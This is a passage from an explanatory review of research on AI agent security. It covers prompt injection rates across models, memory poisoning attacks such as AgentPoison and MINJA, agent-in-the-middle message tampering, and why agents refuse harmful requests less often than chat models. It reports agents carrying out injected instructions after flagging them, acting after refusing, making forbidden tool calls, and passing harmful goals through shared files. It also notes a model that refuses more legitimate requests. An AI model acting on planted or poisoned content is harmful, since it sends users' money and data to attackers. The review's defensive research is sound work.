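| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Claude Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Claude Fable 5: 0.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |

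The claim does not hold as a general rule for the models of 2026. Among Anthropic's models, the newest and strongest did best, which clearly contradicts it. The claim still fits Mistral's models, since the newer and larger Mistral Large 3 did worst. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much effort each developer puts into safety training, though they did not test this directly.

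The low rates call for some caution because the scenarios came from published techniques, so newer models may have seen similar attacks in training, and because the attacks were the same for every model. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model labeled the instruction a prompt injection and then carried it out anyway.

Several different outcomes also counted as a "success" here. The secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in only 255 cases, less than 3% of those scored. But that figure understates the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the agent called one of the attacker's own tools, which in the test recorded the call without forwarding anything.

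Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox and in 3.6% here. The two tests used different attacks, harnesses and definitions of success, so neither number measures the model alone.

The choice of framework made less difference than the choice of model, and the differences between frameworks were mostly accidental. Nine of the twelve configurations had rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked the scenarios where the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls the model requested.

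Some attacks give even a better model few signs that anything is wrong. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on attacks that use tools web pages offer to visiting agents. When the attack relied on persuasive wording in a description, the newer models were usually somewhat harder to fool. When it relied only on the malicious tool being present, they called that tool in 94% and 100% of cases in the two conditions tested. A competent model would choose a malicious tool if it appeared to be the right one for the job.

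### Ordinary software flaws

Agents also have the same kinds of bugs as web applications. In a taint-style flaw, for example, untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation, such as running code or querying a database, without a proper check. In an agent, the input passes through the model first, but an attacker can still take over the server.

In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an automated tester called AgentFuzz to search for such flaws in 20 popular open-source agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacker was a user of the agent's web service. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed that all 34 were exploitable. Twenty-three have received CVE numbers, which identify them in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

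Liu and colleagues trace many of the flaws to agent developers, who often wrote a prompt telling the model to reject dangerous requests instead of checking the input in code, as a web developer would. Known and fairly simple prompt injection techniques got past these instructions. The researchers also reviewed a sample of 83 sensitive operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged. Four had strict checks in code, such as accepting only numbers, and were secure.

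Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, looked for flaws that let a request exhaust an agent's resources until it stops working. Their testing tool, AgentDoS, found 36 in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and 15 have CVE numbers so far. The flaws arose because the agents lacked limits on what they could consume. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) cites work on a slower drain, in which tool results stay in the context and the agent's owner pays for the model to process them again at every step.

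Replacing the model would not fix any of this code. The MCP benchmarks were not designed to find such flaws, so an agent could score well on all three and still let a user take over its server.

### Least privilege, sandboxing and approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk from NVIDIA's AI security team, Lynch and Harang (2025) advise developers to assume that attackers can control the model, and to choose its tools accordingly. The bill-paying assistant needs to read email and make payments, but not to delete messages or open accounts. The bank connection could also limit it to payments of up to 200 euros to payees the user has already saved.

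Limiting an agent's permissions gives incomplete protection because the permissions a task needs are often enough to do harm. For example, an assistant that can pay new payees could be tricked into paying a forger, but without that permission it couldn't pay the first bill from a new electricity company. General-purpose agents are even harder to restrict. Nobody knows in advance what the next request will require, so users are tempted to grant broad access. Research systems such as Progent and CaMeL use code to try to enforce narrower rules for each task.

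A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It can protect the rest of the computer if the agent runs malicious code, but it doesn't protect what is inside it. Liu and colleagues point out that this often includes the key the agent uses to pay for its model. Code can also escape a sandbox. Five of the 34 AgentFuzz flaws required an escape from restrictions on running code, and the researchers managed it each time. A sandbox also doesn't affect actions that the agent is supposed to take outside it, so an agent that is allowed to pay the electricity bill can pay a forger through the same bank connection.

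With user approval, the harness asks the user to confirm an action before it runs. Shaikh and Montaruli note that such a prompt in Agno, one of the frameworks they examined, checks the action but not what prompted the agent to propose it. This matters most for the attacks that worked best in MCPTox, in which the user expects the call and only one value in it is wrong. A prompt to approve an 84-euro payment to the electricity company looks right unless the user compares the account number with the one on an earlier bill.

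People also stop reading approval prompts that appear constantly, and a single request can involve hundreds of tool calls. In the tests of OpenAI's Operator described earlier, attacks succeeded about four times as often when the user approved everything. Approval is more likely to work if prompts are rare and show the detail that matters. For example, the harness could show a prompt only when a payee's account number has changed, with the old number next to the new one.

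## What happens when an agent keeps memory or works with other agents?

Checking a payee's account number against the one on file protects the user only if the number on file is genuine. If the bill-paying assistant saved that number from a forged email last month, the numbers will match and the payment will look routine. Researchers call this memory poisoning, which means getting false or malicious content into an agent's stored state so that it affects later tasks.

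### Where an agent keeps text

The model's current context normally disappears when the session ends. Stored notes are short entries that the agent or its harness saves for later, like the bill-paying assistant's note about the joint account. A retrieval store is a larger collection of documents or records of past tasks. The harness searches it for the few entries most similar to the current request, usually by converting the request and each entry into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the lists.

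*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for text in the context to enter lasting memory. The agent can follow an explicit instruction, perhaps on a web page, to remember something. It can follow an instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems useful. The harness can summarise a long session and keep the summary. The agent can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill. In the last three cases, the model judges what is worth keeping, so a plausible false statement can enter memory even if it contains no instruction.

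### From a forged email to a wrong payment

The forged email might say that the electricity company has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the new account number and uses it in a later session to pay a genuine bill.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the two sessions as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

where M is the memory, U is the input in the first session and W is whatever the system chooses to save. In the later session, R retrieves entries that suit the new input U′, and the model G produces the response y. The attacker influences only U. For the attack to work, the system has to save the false entry, retrieve it later and act on it:

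P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of these probabilities were 80%, the whole attack would succeed about half the time. Many published figures cover only one of the probabilities, and papers label them differently. Dash and colleagues, for instance, use "attack success rate" for the share of cases in which the agent saves the malicious entry.

### Why the cause is hard to trace

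A log of the session with the wrong payment shows a genuine request and bill, and a note in the assistant's own words. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) points out that the stored version may not repeat the original text, so searching the memory for the attacker's wording may find nothing. The note may also sound more certain than its source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it.

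When an agent acts on a false memory entry, it can create more false entries. After the payment, the assistant may save a record that it paid the bill to this account, which then looks like independent support for the account number. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found entries derived from false ones in all five memory systems they tested. Removing the original entry may then help little. Lin and colleagues summarise a study of agents that learn skills from earlier skills, in which deleting the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

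The user may not notice anything wrong either. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed agents a document containing an unauthorised rule, such as a different recipient for expense payments, then removed it and gave the agents an ordinary task in a new session. Across four combinations of agent and model, retained rules changed the decision in 59% to 76% of cases. In 56% of cases on average, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and showed no abnormal behaviour. These rates exclude rules that the agents failed to save, and the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which made saving more likely.

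### AgentPoison and MINJA

The two most-cited attacks on agent memory make different assumptions about the attacker. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked the retrieval stores of a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, which looks up health records. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or versions of Llama 3. The attacker could add a few records to the store and had full access to the model that computes embeddings. The attack also required the user's request to contain a trigger phrase, which Chen and colleagues optimised so that requests containing it would match the poisoned records much better than any other records.

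On average, the agent retrieved only poisoned records in 81.2% of tests, and the intended harm followed in 62.6%. Chen and colleagues say they poisoned less than 0.1% of entries. That matches their counts for the driving agent (20 records added to about 23,000) and the question-answering agent (4 added to about 10,000), but EHRAgent had 2 poisoned records in a store of about 700, or nearly 0.3%.

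The 62.6% may also include ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues ran an older attack on one configuration of the question-answering agent. In 1.2% of tests, all the records the agent retrieved were poisoned, and it never took the target action as a result, yet the attack scored 45.1% for final harm. The same agent got about half its answers wrong with no attack.

Few attackers can edit an agent's memory store or insert a phrase into someone else's request. MINJA, an attack introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), requires neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all users and retrieves past records as worked examples. By asking questions, the attacker leads the agent to record misleading reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's ID. When someone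 else asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves this reasoning and looks up the wrong patient.

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attacker planted a malicious record in the agent's memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the agents followed the attacker's reasoning for 76.8% of later questions on the targeted subject. However, the memories started empty or with four records, and other users contributed only 30 to 50 queries during the attack.

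On one hospital database, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shop. Dong and colleagues suggest that queries in the first database are short and similar for every patient, so the records of ordinary queries compete more strongly with the poisoned ones.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a memory that already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 6% against GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero against Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, the rates rose to 38% and 27%. The test used only one pair of patients, so it is weak evidence about hospitals, but it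 shows how much MINJA's success depends on what is already in the memory and how many records the agent retrieves.

### Poisoning by outsiders

MINJA requires an account on a shared system, which a stranger who emails the bill-paying assistant does not have. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested attackers who could only send messages. In its main example, an email says that a colleague has a new address, the assistant saves the address, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across five agents and four models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% of attacks affected later behaviour. The high save rate is unsurprising, since agents with long-term memory tend to save every interaction.

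Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on newer models. The attacker controlled a document that the user gave to an assistant, and wanted the assistant to save a false memory that would change its later actions. In the results below, the model itself decided what to save, and the later request was on a related subject.

| Model | Saved the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Acted on it after retrieval |
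|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's headline range of 60% to 89% comes from the last column. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, attacks on the agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. When the later request was on an unrelated subject, they succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

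Claude Sonnet 4.6 was safest because it rarely saved these memories, but it still acted on most of those it retrieved. It saved false memories about matters such as a user's preferences or beliefs more often, in 64% of cases. The harness also affected the results, as GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

Dash and colleagues ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, to isolate the effect of the agent's design. HERMES saved the malicious content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once saved, the content influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases for HERMES and 17.4% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of roughly 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES copies its notes into the system prompt at the start of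 each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

Yang and colleagues followed poisoned memories for longest. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, planting a malicious instruction in a single tool result and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. When all the tasks were in one area, such as banking, the instruction affected 8% to 21% of later tasks. After they optimised its wording for each memory system, it affected 9% to 46%.

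They also ran tasks from several areas after filling the memory with about 48 earlier conversations. These are probably the most realistic conditions in any of the tests, and the attack was much weaker:

| Memory system | Instruction saved | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 4.7% | 31% |
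| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 5.3% | 45% |

Four of the systems still saved the instruction almost every time. The main change was that older memories competed with it for retrieval. Graphiti's design also happens to help, because it answers searches with extracted facts about how things are related. In one banking run, it stored the planted text word for word, but the extracted facts did not include the instruction.

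The last two columns give very different impressions of the risk. With Memora, the attack affected about one later task in twenty, but it succeeded at least once in almost half the runs. If the agent can make payments, one success may be enough to cause harm. An organisation that has just deployed its agent also lacks the protection of a full memory, because the memory starts out empty.

### Messages from other agents

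Suppose the user replaces the assistant with two agents, one that reads email and one that makes payments. The payment agent never sees the forged bill, only a message from the mail agent asking it to pay 84 euros to a certain account. It may trust this message because it came from a fellow agent. The payment agent is then a confused deputy, misled indirectly through the mail agent. The user authorized it to pay the electricity company, but the message does not show whether the account belongs to that company or who supplied the account number.

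Planted instructions can also spread when agents repeat them to each other. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack in which an agent that reads a malicious prompt repeats it in its output, which the next agent then reads. The paper compares this to a computer virus and reports that systems were highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their messages. Lin and colleagues cite a simulation in which a malicious input spread through random pairwise chats among up to a million agents based on LLaVA-1.5, an early image-reading model. They also cite a test in which each infected email assistant sent the prompt to its user's contacts without anyone clicking anything.

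*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, in which an attacker intercepts the messages between one agent and the others and uses a language model to alter them. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most arrangements of agents and up to 98.5% of the time in a chain. It succeeded every time against MetaGPT, a system whose agents take different roles in developing software.

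In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it, which probably explains the higher rate. If someone alters a message early on, later agents have no other source to check it against. When several agents report to the same agent, an unaltered message may contradict the altered one. But extra connections also give a self-copying prompt more ways to spread, so the safest arrangement depends on the attack.

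These percentages assume an attacker who can already alter messages inside the system, which is far more access than a stranger sending an email has. They also depend on the attacker's goal. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) reproduced the attack and counted it as successful if the agents refused to do their task. That is a serious disruption, but it is much easier to cause than a fraudulent payment.

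*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to attack multi-agent systems and reports results for all of them on a six-agent system modelled on real deployments. Injections succeeded in 31.2% of cases without added defences and in 4.2% after four changes to the system's architecture. The reduction is encouraging, but it was measured on only one system.

### Checking what goes into memory

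The simplest protection is to keep the agent from saving false content. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. For attacks on the agents' actions, this reduced the share of false memories saved from 91.5% to 1.5% for GPT-5.5, but only from 88.5% to 28% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With an automatically optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false memories about preferences and beliefs. When they adapted the attack to that warning, the rate rose to 64.6%.

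Prompt injection detectors help less when the planted text merely states something false, such as a forged change of account number. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signs such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records of past work.

Sunil and colleagues had a model help score how trustworthy each new record was before it entered the agent's memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records and gave every one a perfect score, though 54 of them were malicious. The score mostly reflected the model's confidence, which was high for well-worded attacks.

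Torres and colleagues combined a stricter policy for saving entries with a second check at retrieval, and reported far fewer successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. A check at retrieval can use information about what the agent is about to do with the entry. For example, a new account number may look harmless in the store but suspicious just before a payment.

### Keeping records of origin

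Lin and colleagues argue that a system should be able to identify who authorised each memory entry and trace the entry back through every summary to its source. The bill-paying assistant's note would then show that the account number came from an unverified email, and the harness could refuse to use it for payments. One design they describe, MemLineage, attaches signed records of origin to memories and checks them before sensitive actions. The paper on another, TMA-NM, checks that design's rules in a small formal model. This check can show that the rules are consistent, but it assumes that the software labels every source correctly.

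Knowing where a statement came from does not establish whether it is true. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy but also exclude legitimate evidence. For example, an electricity company might really change its bank account, and its email about the change would have the same origin label as a forged one.

### Expiry, deletion and separate stores

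Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm, but they give little protection against an attacker who can choose the timing. Dong and colleagues note that a malicious user can plant a record just before the victim's request. The defence built by Sunil and colleagues gradually reduces trust in stored records, but in their test this would not have removed any of the malicious records that had perfect scores.

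Revocation means withdrawing an entry and everything derived from it. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that makes every memory recorded as derived from a deleted source unreadable. When the agent had summarised whole conversations, deleting 1% of the conversation turns made 73% of the derived memories unreadable, and the score on a question-answering test fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion removed only 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score barely changed. Summarising fewer turns at a time therefore means that much less useful memory is lost when cleaning up after an attack. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory is another option, but it cannot recover a payment the agent has already made.

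Giving each user a separate memory store would block the version of MINJA that relies on shared memory, unless the attacker took over the victim's account. Lin and colleagues also cite tests with synthetic users in which separating the stores, or checking who owned each entry, prevented one user's data from reaching another. Neither measure stops a forged email from poisoning the recipient's own store. Agents can also leave text outside the official memory. In another study that Lin and colleagues describe, researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory tool, and some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

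### Limits on each agent

Systems with several agents need similar checks on messages. Lee and Tiwari propose LLM Tagging, which labels messages that come from other agents, and report that it greatly reduced the spread of malicious prompts when they combined it with existing safeguards. But if a mail agent sends a payment agent an account number that came from a stranger, this kind of label identifies only the mail agent. To trace the number to the stranger, the payment agent would also need a record of where the number came from.

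Each agent can also have its own permissions. The mail agent doesn't need access to the bank, and the payment agent doesn't need to be able to add payees. The limit suggested in the previous section, allowing payments only to payees the user has already saved, works only if the list of payees is stored where the agents cannot change it, such as on the bank's own website. If the list is in the agents' memory, an attacker who poisons the memory can add payees to it.

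## Does a model that refuses in chat also refuse as an agent?

An agent's user can also be the one who wants to do harm. Suppose a user asks the bill-paying assistant to send fake electricity bills to the neighbours. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and many models would refuse to write a fake bill in a chat. The assistant may run on the same model, but it can also send the bills. If its harness makes the model less likely to refuse, refusal rates measured in chat will overstate the assistant's safety.

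### The same request in both settings

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. Each task has a chat version with nearly the same wording. For example, the chat version of one task asks for a manipulative email, and the browser version asks the agent to write and send it. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, mostly on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged whether the agents attempted the harm, regardless of whether they succeeded.

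GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 12% in chat to 74% in the browser, the highest agent rate among the eight models tested. GPT-4 Turbo reached 67% as an agent, and the other six ranged from 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 25% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Refusal fell least between chat and browser for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus, so even 2024 models could avoid a large drop.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) found a smaller gap. The benchmark has 110 explicitly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and each requires several simulated tools. Some of the tasks are paired with similar requests that a chat model could answer directly. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these chat requests and 50% of the matching agent tasks. Three Claude 3 and 3.5 models each refused about seven percentage points less often as agents. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/44, so the comparison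 probably covers 44 requests, and a seven-point difference would be only three requests.

For coding agents, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, report that adding an agent harness made requests for malicious programs 1.6 times as successful. The comparison uses openly malicious requests and an empty folder, with OpenHands as the harness:

| Model | Harmful output without a harness | Harmful output as an agent |
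|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 15% |
| OpenAI o1 | 10% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 26% |
| Mistral Large | 32% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |

The factor of 1.6 is the average of the seven models' separate ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models with low starting rates. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, a factor of 1.4. GPT-4.1's success rate fell because, after agreeing to help, it often asked a clarifying question that nobody was there to answer, not because it refused more. It agreed to help in about 35% of cases. In a different harness, SWE-agent, it produced harmful output for 29% of these requests.

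### Adding the harness piece by piece

A finished agent differs from a chat model in many ways, so these comparisons cannot show which difference matters. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) used an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. Every version used GPT-4o and received ten harmful requests three times each. Raters, mostly human, then sorted each version's 30 responses into five levels, with clear refusal as the safest.

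| Component added | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| The user's goal placed in the system prompt | 28 of 30 (93.3%) |
| Actions generated step by step | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| A stream of past events | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |

Because the model stayed the same, this is causal evidence that parts of a harness can weaken refusal. But it covers only one model and ten requests, and three runs of the same request are not independent. The two refusals lost in the second row could easily be chance, and the eight lost in the third could come from only three requests. A model that does not refuse may still fail to complete the harmful task.

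The ablation also cannot show why a component matters. A stream of past events makes the context longer, adds text from websites and shows the model what it has already done, and any of these could be the reason it matters.

### Which explanations hold up?

Context length alone doesn't seem to explain why models refuse less often as agents. When Kumar and colleagues put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before their chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 Pro became more likely to comply. Giving the models tools without the rest of the browser agent also left them about as robust as in chat. These results don't rule out an effect from long contexts combined with tools, or from contexts filled with the agent's own actions.

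Another proposed explanation is that the harness labels the user's request as coming from a more trusted source, such as the system prompt, which might make the model less likely to refuse a harmful goal. The only direct evidence for this is the loss of two refusals in 30, which is very weak.

A harness may also reword the request, and wording matters. When Saha and colleagues described the same kinds of malicious program without telltale words, the success rate against the GPT-4.1 agent rose from 15% to 49%. But they changed the user's wording themselves, so it is still conjecture that rewording by a harness has the same effect.

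A more plausible explanation is that agents judge each step separately. One click on an advertisement is harmless, while hundreds of clicks can be fraud. The ablation supports a role for step-by-step action, but the agents' logs suggest a simpler reason. A refusal normally ends the attempt in chat, whereas an agent harness may continue its loop after the model refuses.

Kumar and colleagues found runs in which an agent refused several times and then acted anyway. Saha and colleagues saw how this could happen in OpenHands, where the harness sent the model a scripted message to continue after it refused. The model then often reinterpreted the task as writing an educational example and expanded the example into a full program over later steps.

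Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time it is asked, and each decision is independent. Over ten steps, the limit in BrowserART, it would fail to refuse at least once in 40% of runs (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real decisions are not independent, but the example shows that a harness could produce many more failures without making the model less likely to refuse at any single step. Running the same agents with and without the message to continue would test this. Saha and colleagues recommend work on agents that maintain a refusal through later steps.

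The most common explanation is that developers train refusal mostly on chats. Kumar and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and Andriushchenko and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. Testing it properly would require training two copies of a model, one with examples of agents refusing and one without.

### Inside the model

The closest evidence on what happens inside a model comes from Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They tested five open models with 384 harmful requests each, in finance, healthcare, education and law. Every request had a chat version and a version with tools. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by asking for protected data. Their main measure is:

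D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

The third column below gives D. The last column, derived from their other figures, shows how often the model made an unsafe call when it had *not* refused in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (D) | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
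| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe tool call less likely for every model, though only slightly for Qwen3-14B. Command R 7B's low rate of unsafe calls is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often called no tool even when the request was harmless. It called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call it made for a harmful request was unsafe.

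Gupta and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations for harmful and harmless chat requests, and used the average difference as a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the request came with tools. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call.

One experiment tested whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls by resetting it to its value in the matching chat. The reset prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. The models mostly stopped calling tools instead of making safer calls.

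The weakened signal therefore explains part of the failure, but the evidence is limited. Removing the signal made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, so the signal does not always increase refusal. The versions with tools were also worded differently, with explicit mentions of the tools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the prompt. It also doesn't show that chat-heavy training weakened the signal.

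### Has the gap narrowed?

The October 2026 comparison by Gupta and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested stronger models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Users asked for confidential data, mostly using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusal training. The test compared each agent's tool calls with its final message in the same run to measure whether its words and actions agreed. Because there was no separate chat version, the test can't establish whether the model would have refused in chat.

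With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Most of Claude's advantage came from using no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call but still refused in its final message in 21% of runs, compared with 2% to 8% for the other models. Some of these runs may be late refusals, in which the agent fetched confidential records and then declined to reveal them. A late refusal limits the damage if the agent has only read a file, but it doesn't help if the agent has already made a payment.

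The system prompt had a large effect. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs. This rose to 73% when they added an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and fell to 16% when they instead encouraged it to use tools freely. Older models also responded to safety instructions. In AgentHarm, one such instruction raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 49% to 83%. Saha and colleagues found that a different safety instruction made four of five coding agents much less likely to comply with harmful requests, but had almost no effect on Qwen3-235B.

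These experiments changed only the instructions, so they provide better causal evidence than there is for most of the explanations above. The agent's developer can also control the instructions. But instructions did not eliminate the problem. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls in code did not detectably reduce how often models attempted them, although it did reduce how much personal data reached the agents' replies.

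Newer results from developers are mixed. In its 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model), Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code's cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refuses more legitimate ones too. Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5 between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of coding and computer-use safety.

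Agents built on some newer models therefore refuse more reliably, but the gap between chat and agent may not have narrowed. Measuring the gap requires matched requests in both settings, and the cards report chat and agent safety as separate evaluations. A narrower gap would not necessarily mean a safer agent, either, because worse behaviour in chat would narrow it even if the agent had not improved. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

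Even in chat, the surrounding software affects how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled them better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An organisation that builds its own agent through the API has to write such instructions itself, and the agent's refusal rate will depend partly on how well those instructions work with its tools.

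## What do surveys of the research establish?

Most studies of agent security test one kind of attack on a few models, in a harness the researchers chose. Surveys collect many studies, label each one and count the labels. The counts reflect what researchers have worked on, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous each attack is, which someone about to deploy the bill-paying assistant would need to know to decide which attacks to address first. The same label also often means different things in different surveys.

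*AI Agents Under Threat*, by Deng and colleagues, is an early survey. Baek and colleagues summarise it as grouping the field's problems into four gaps: users' inputs over several steps, the agent's internal execution, the environments it works in, and its interactions with untrusted outside parties. Newer surveys have far more research to cover. Ling and colleagues found 3 papers from 2023 that met their criteria and 121 from 2025.

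### Four recent surveys

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target and by how long they take to do harm.

| Survey | Papers | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 247, from January 2023 to April 2026 | Work on agent security that involves something specific to agents, such as tools, lasting memory or messages between agents |
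| Shahriar and colleagues | 274, of which 86 concern threats | Threats to agents, defences, and agents that do security work such as finding bugs |
| Baek and colleagues | 66, from 2022 to 2026 | Threats that exploit or affect an agent's own capabilities |
| Chu | 116, from January 2021 to April 2026 | Papers at leading conferences, preprints with at least 20 citations, and newer preprints on neglected topics |

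Baek and colleagues also sorted known threats into 32 families, then looked for studies that had attacked a working agent and released code, data or attack texts for others to inspect. They found only 22 such studies. Sixteen of these tested single agents, and seven tested a defence.

The four schemes can put one attack in quite different places. Take the forged email whose false account number the assistant saves and then uses a month later. In the tuple of Ling and colleagues, the attack passes from a tool into memory (T→M) and from memory into next month's plan (M→P). Shahriar and colleagues would record the channel it came through, here a tool's response, and the stage of the loop at which the agent failed. Baek and colleagues write a threat as

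T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

where S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary the attack crossed, P is the security property it violated and A is the kind of agent on which researchers have tested it. For the forged email, these would be the memory, the boundary between agent and tool, the integrity of stored knowledge, and a single agent. The notation does not record the order of events, so the month's delay disappears.

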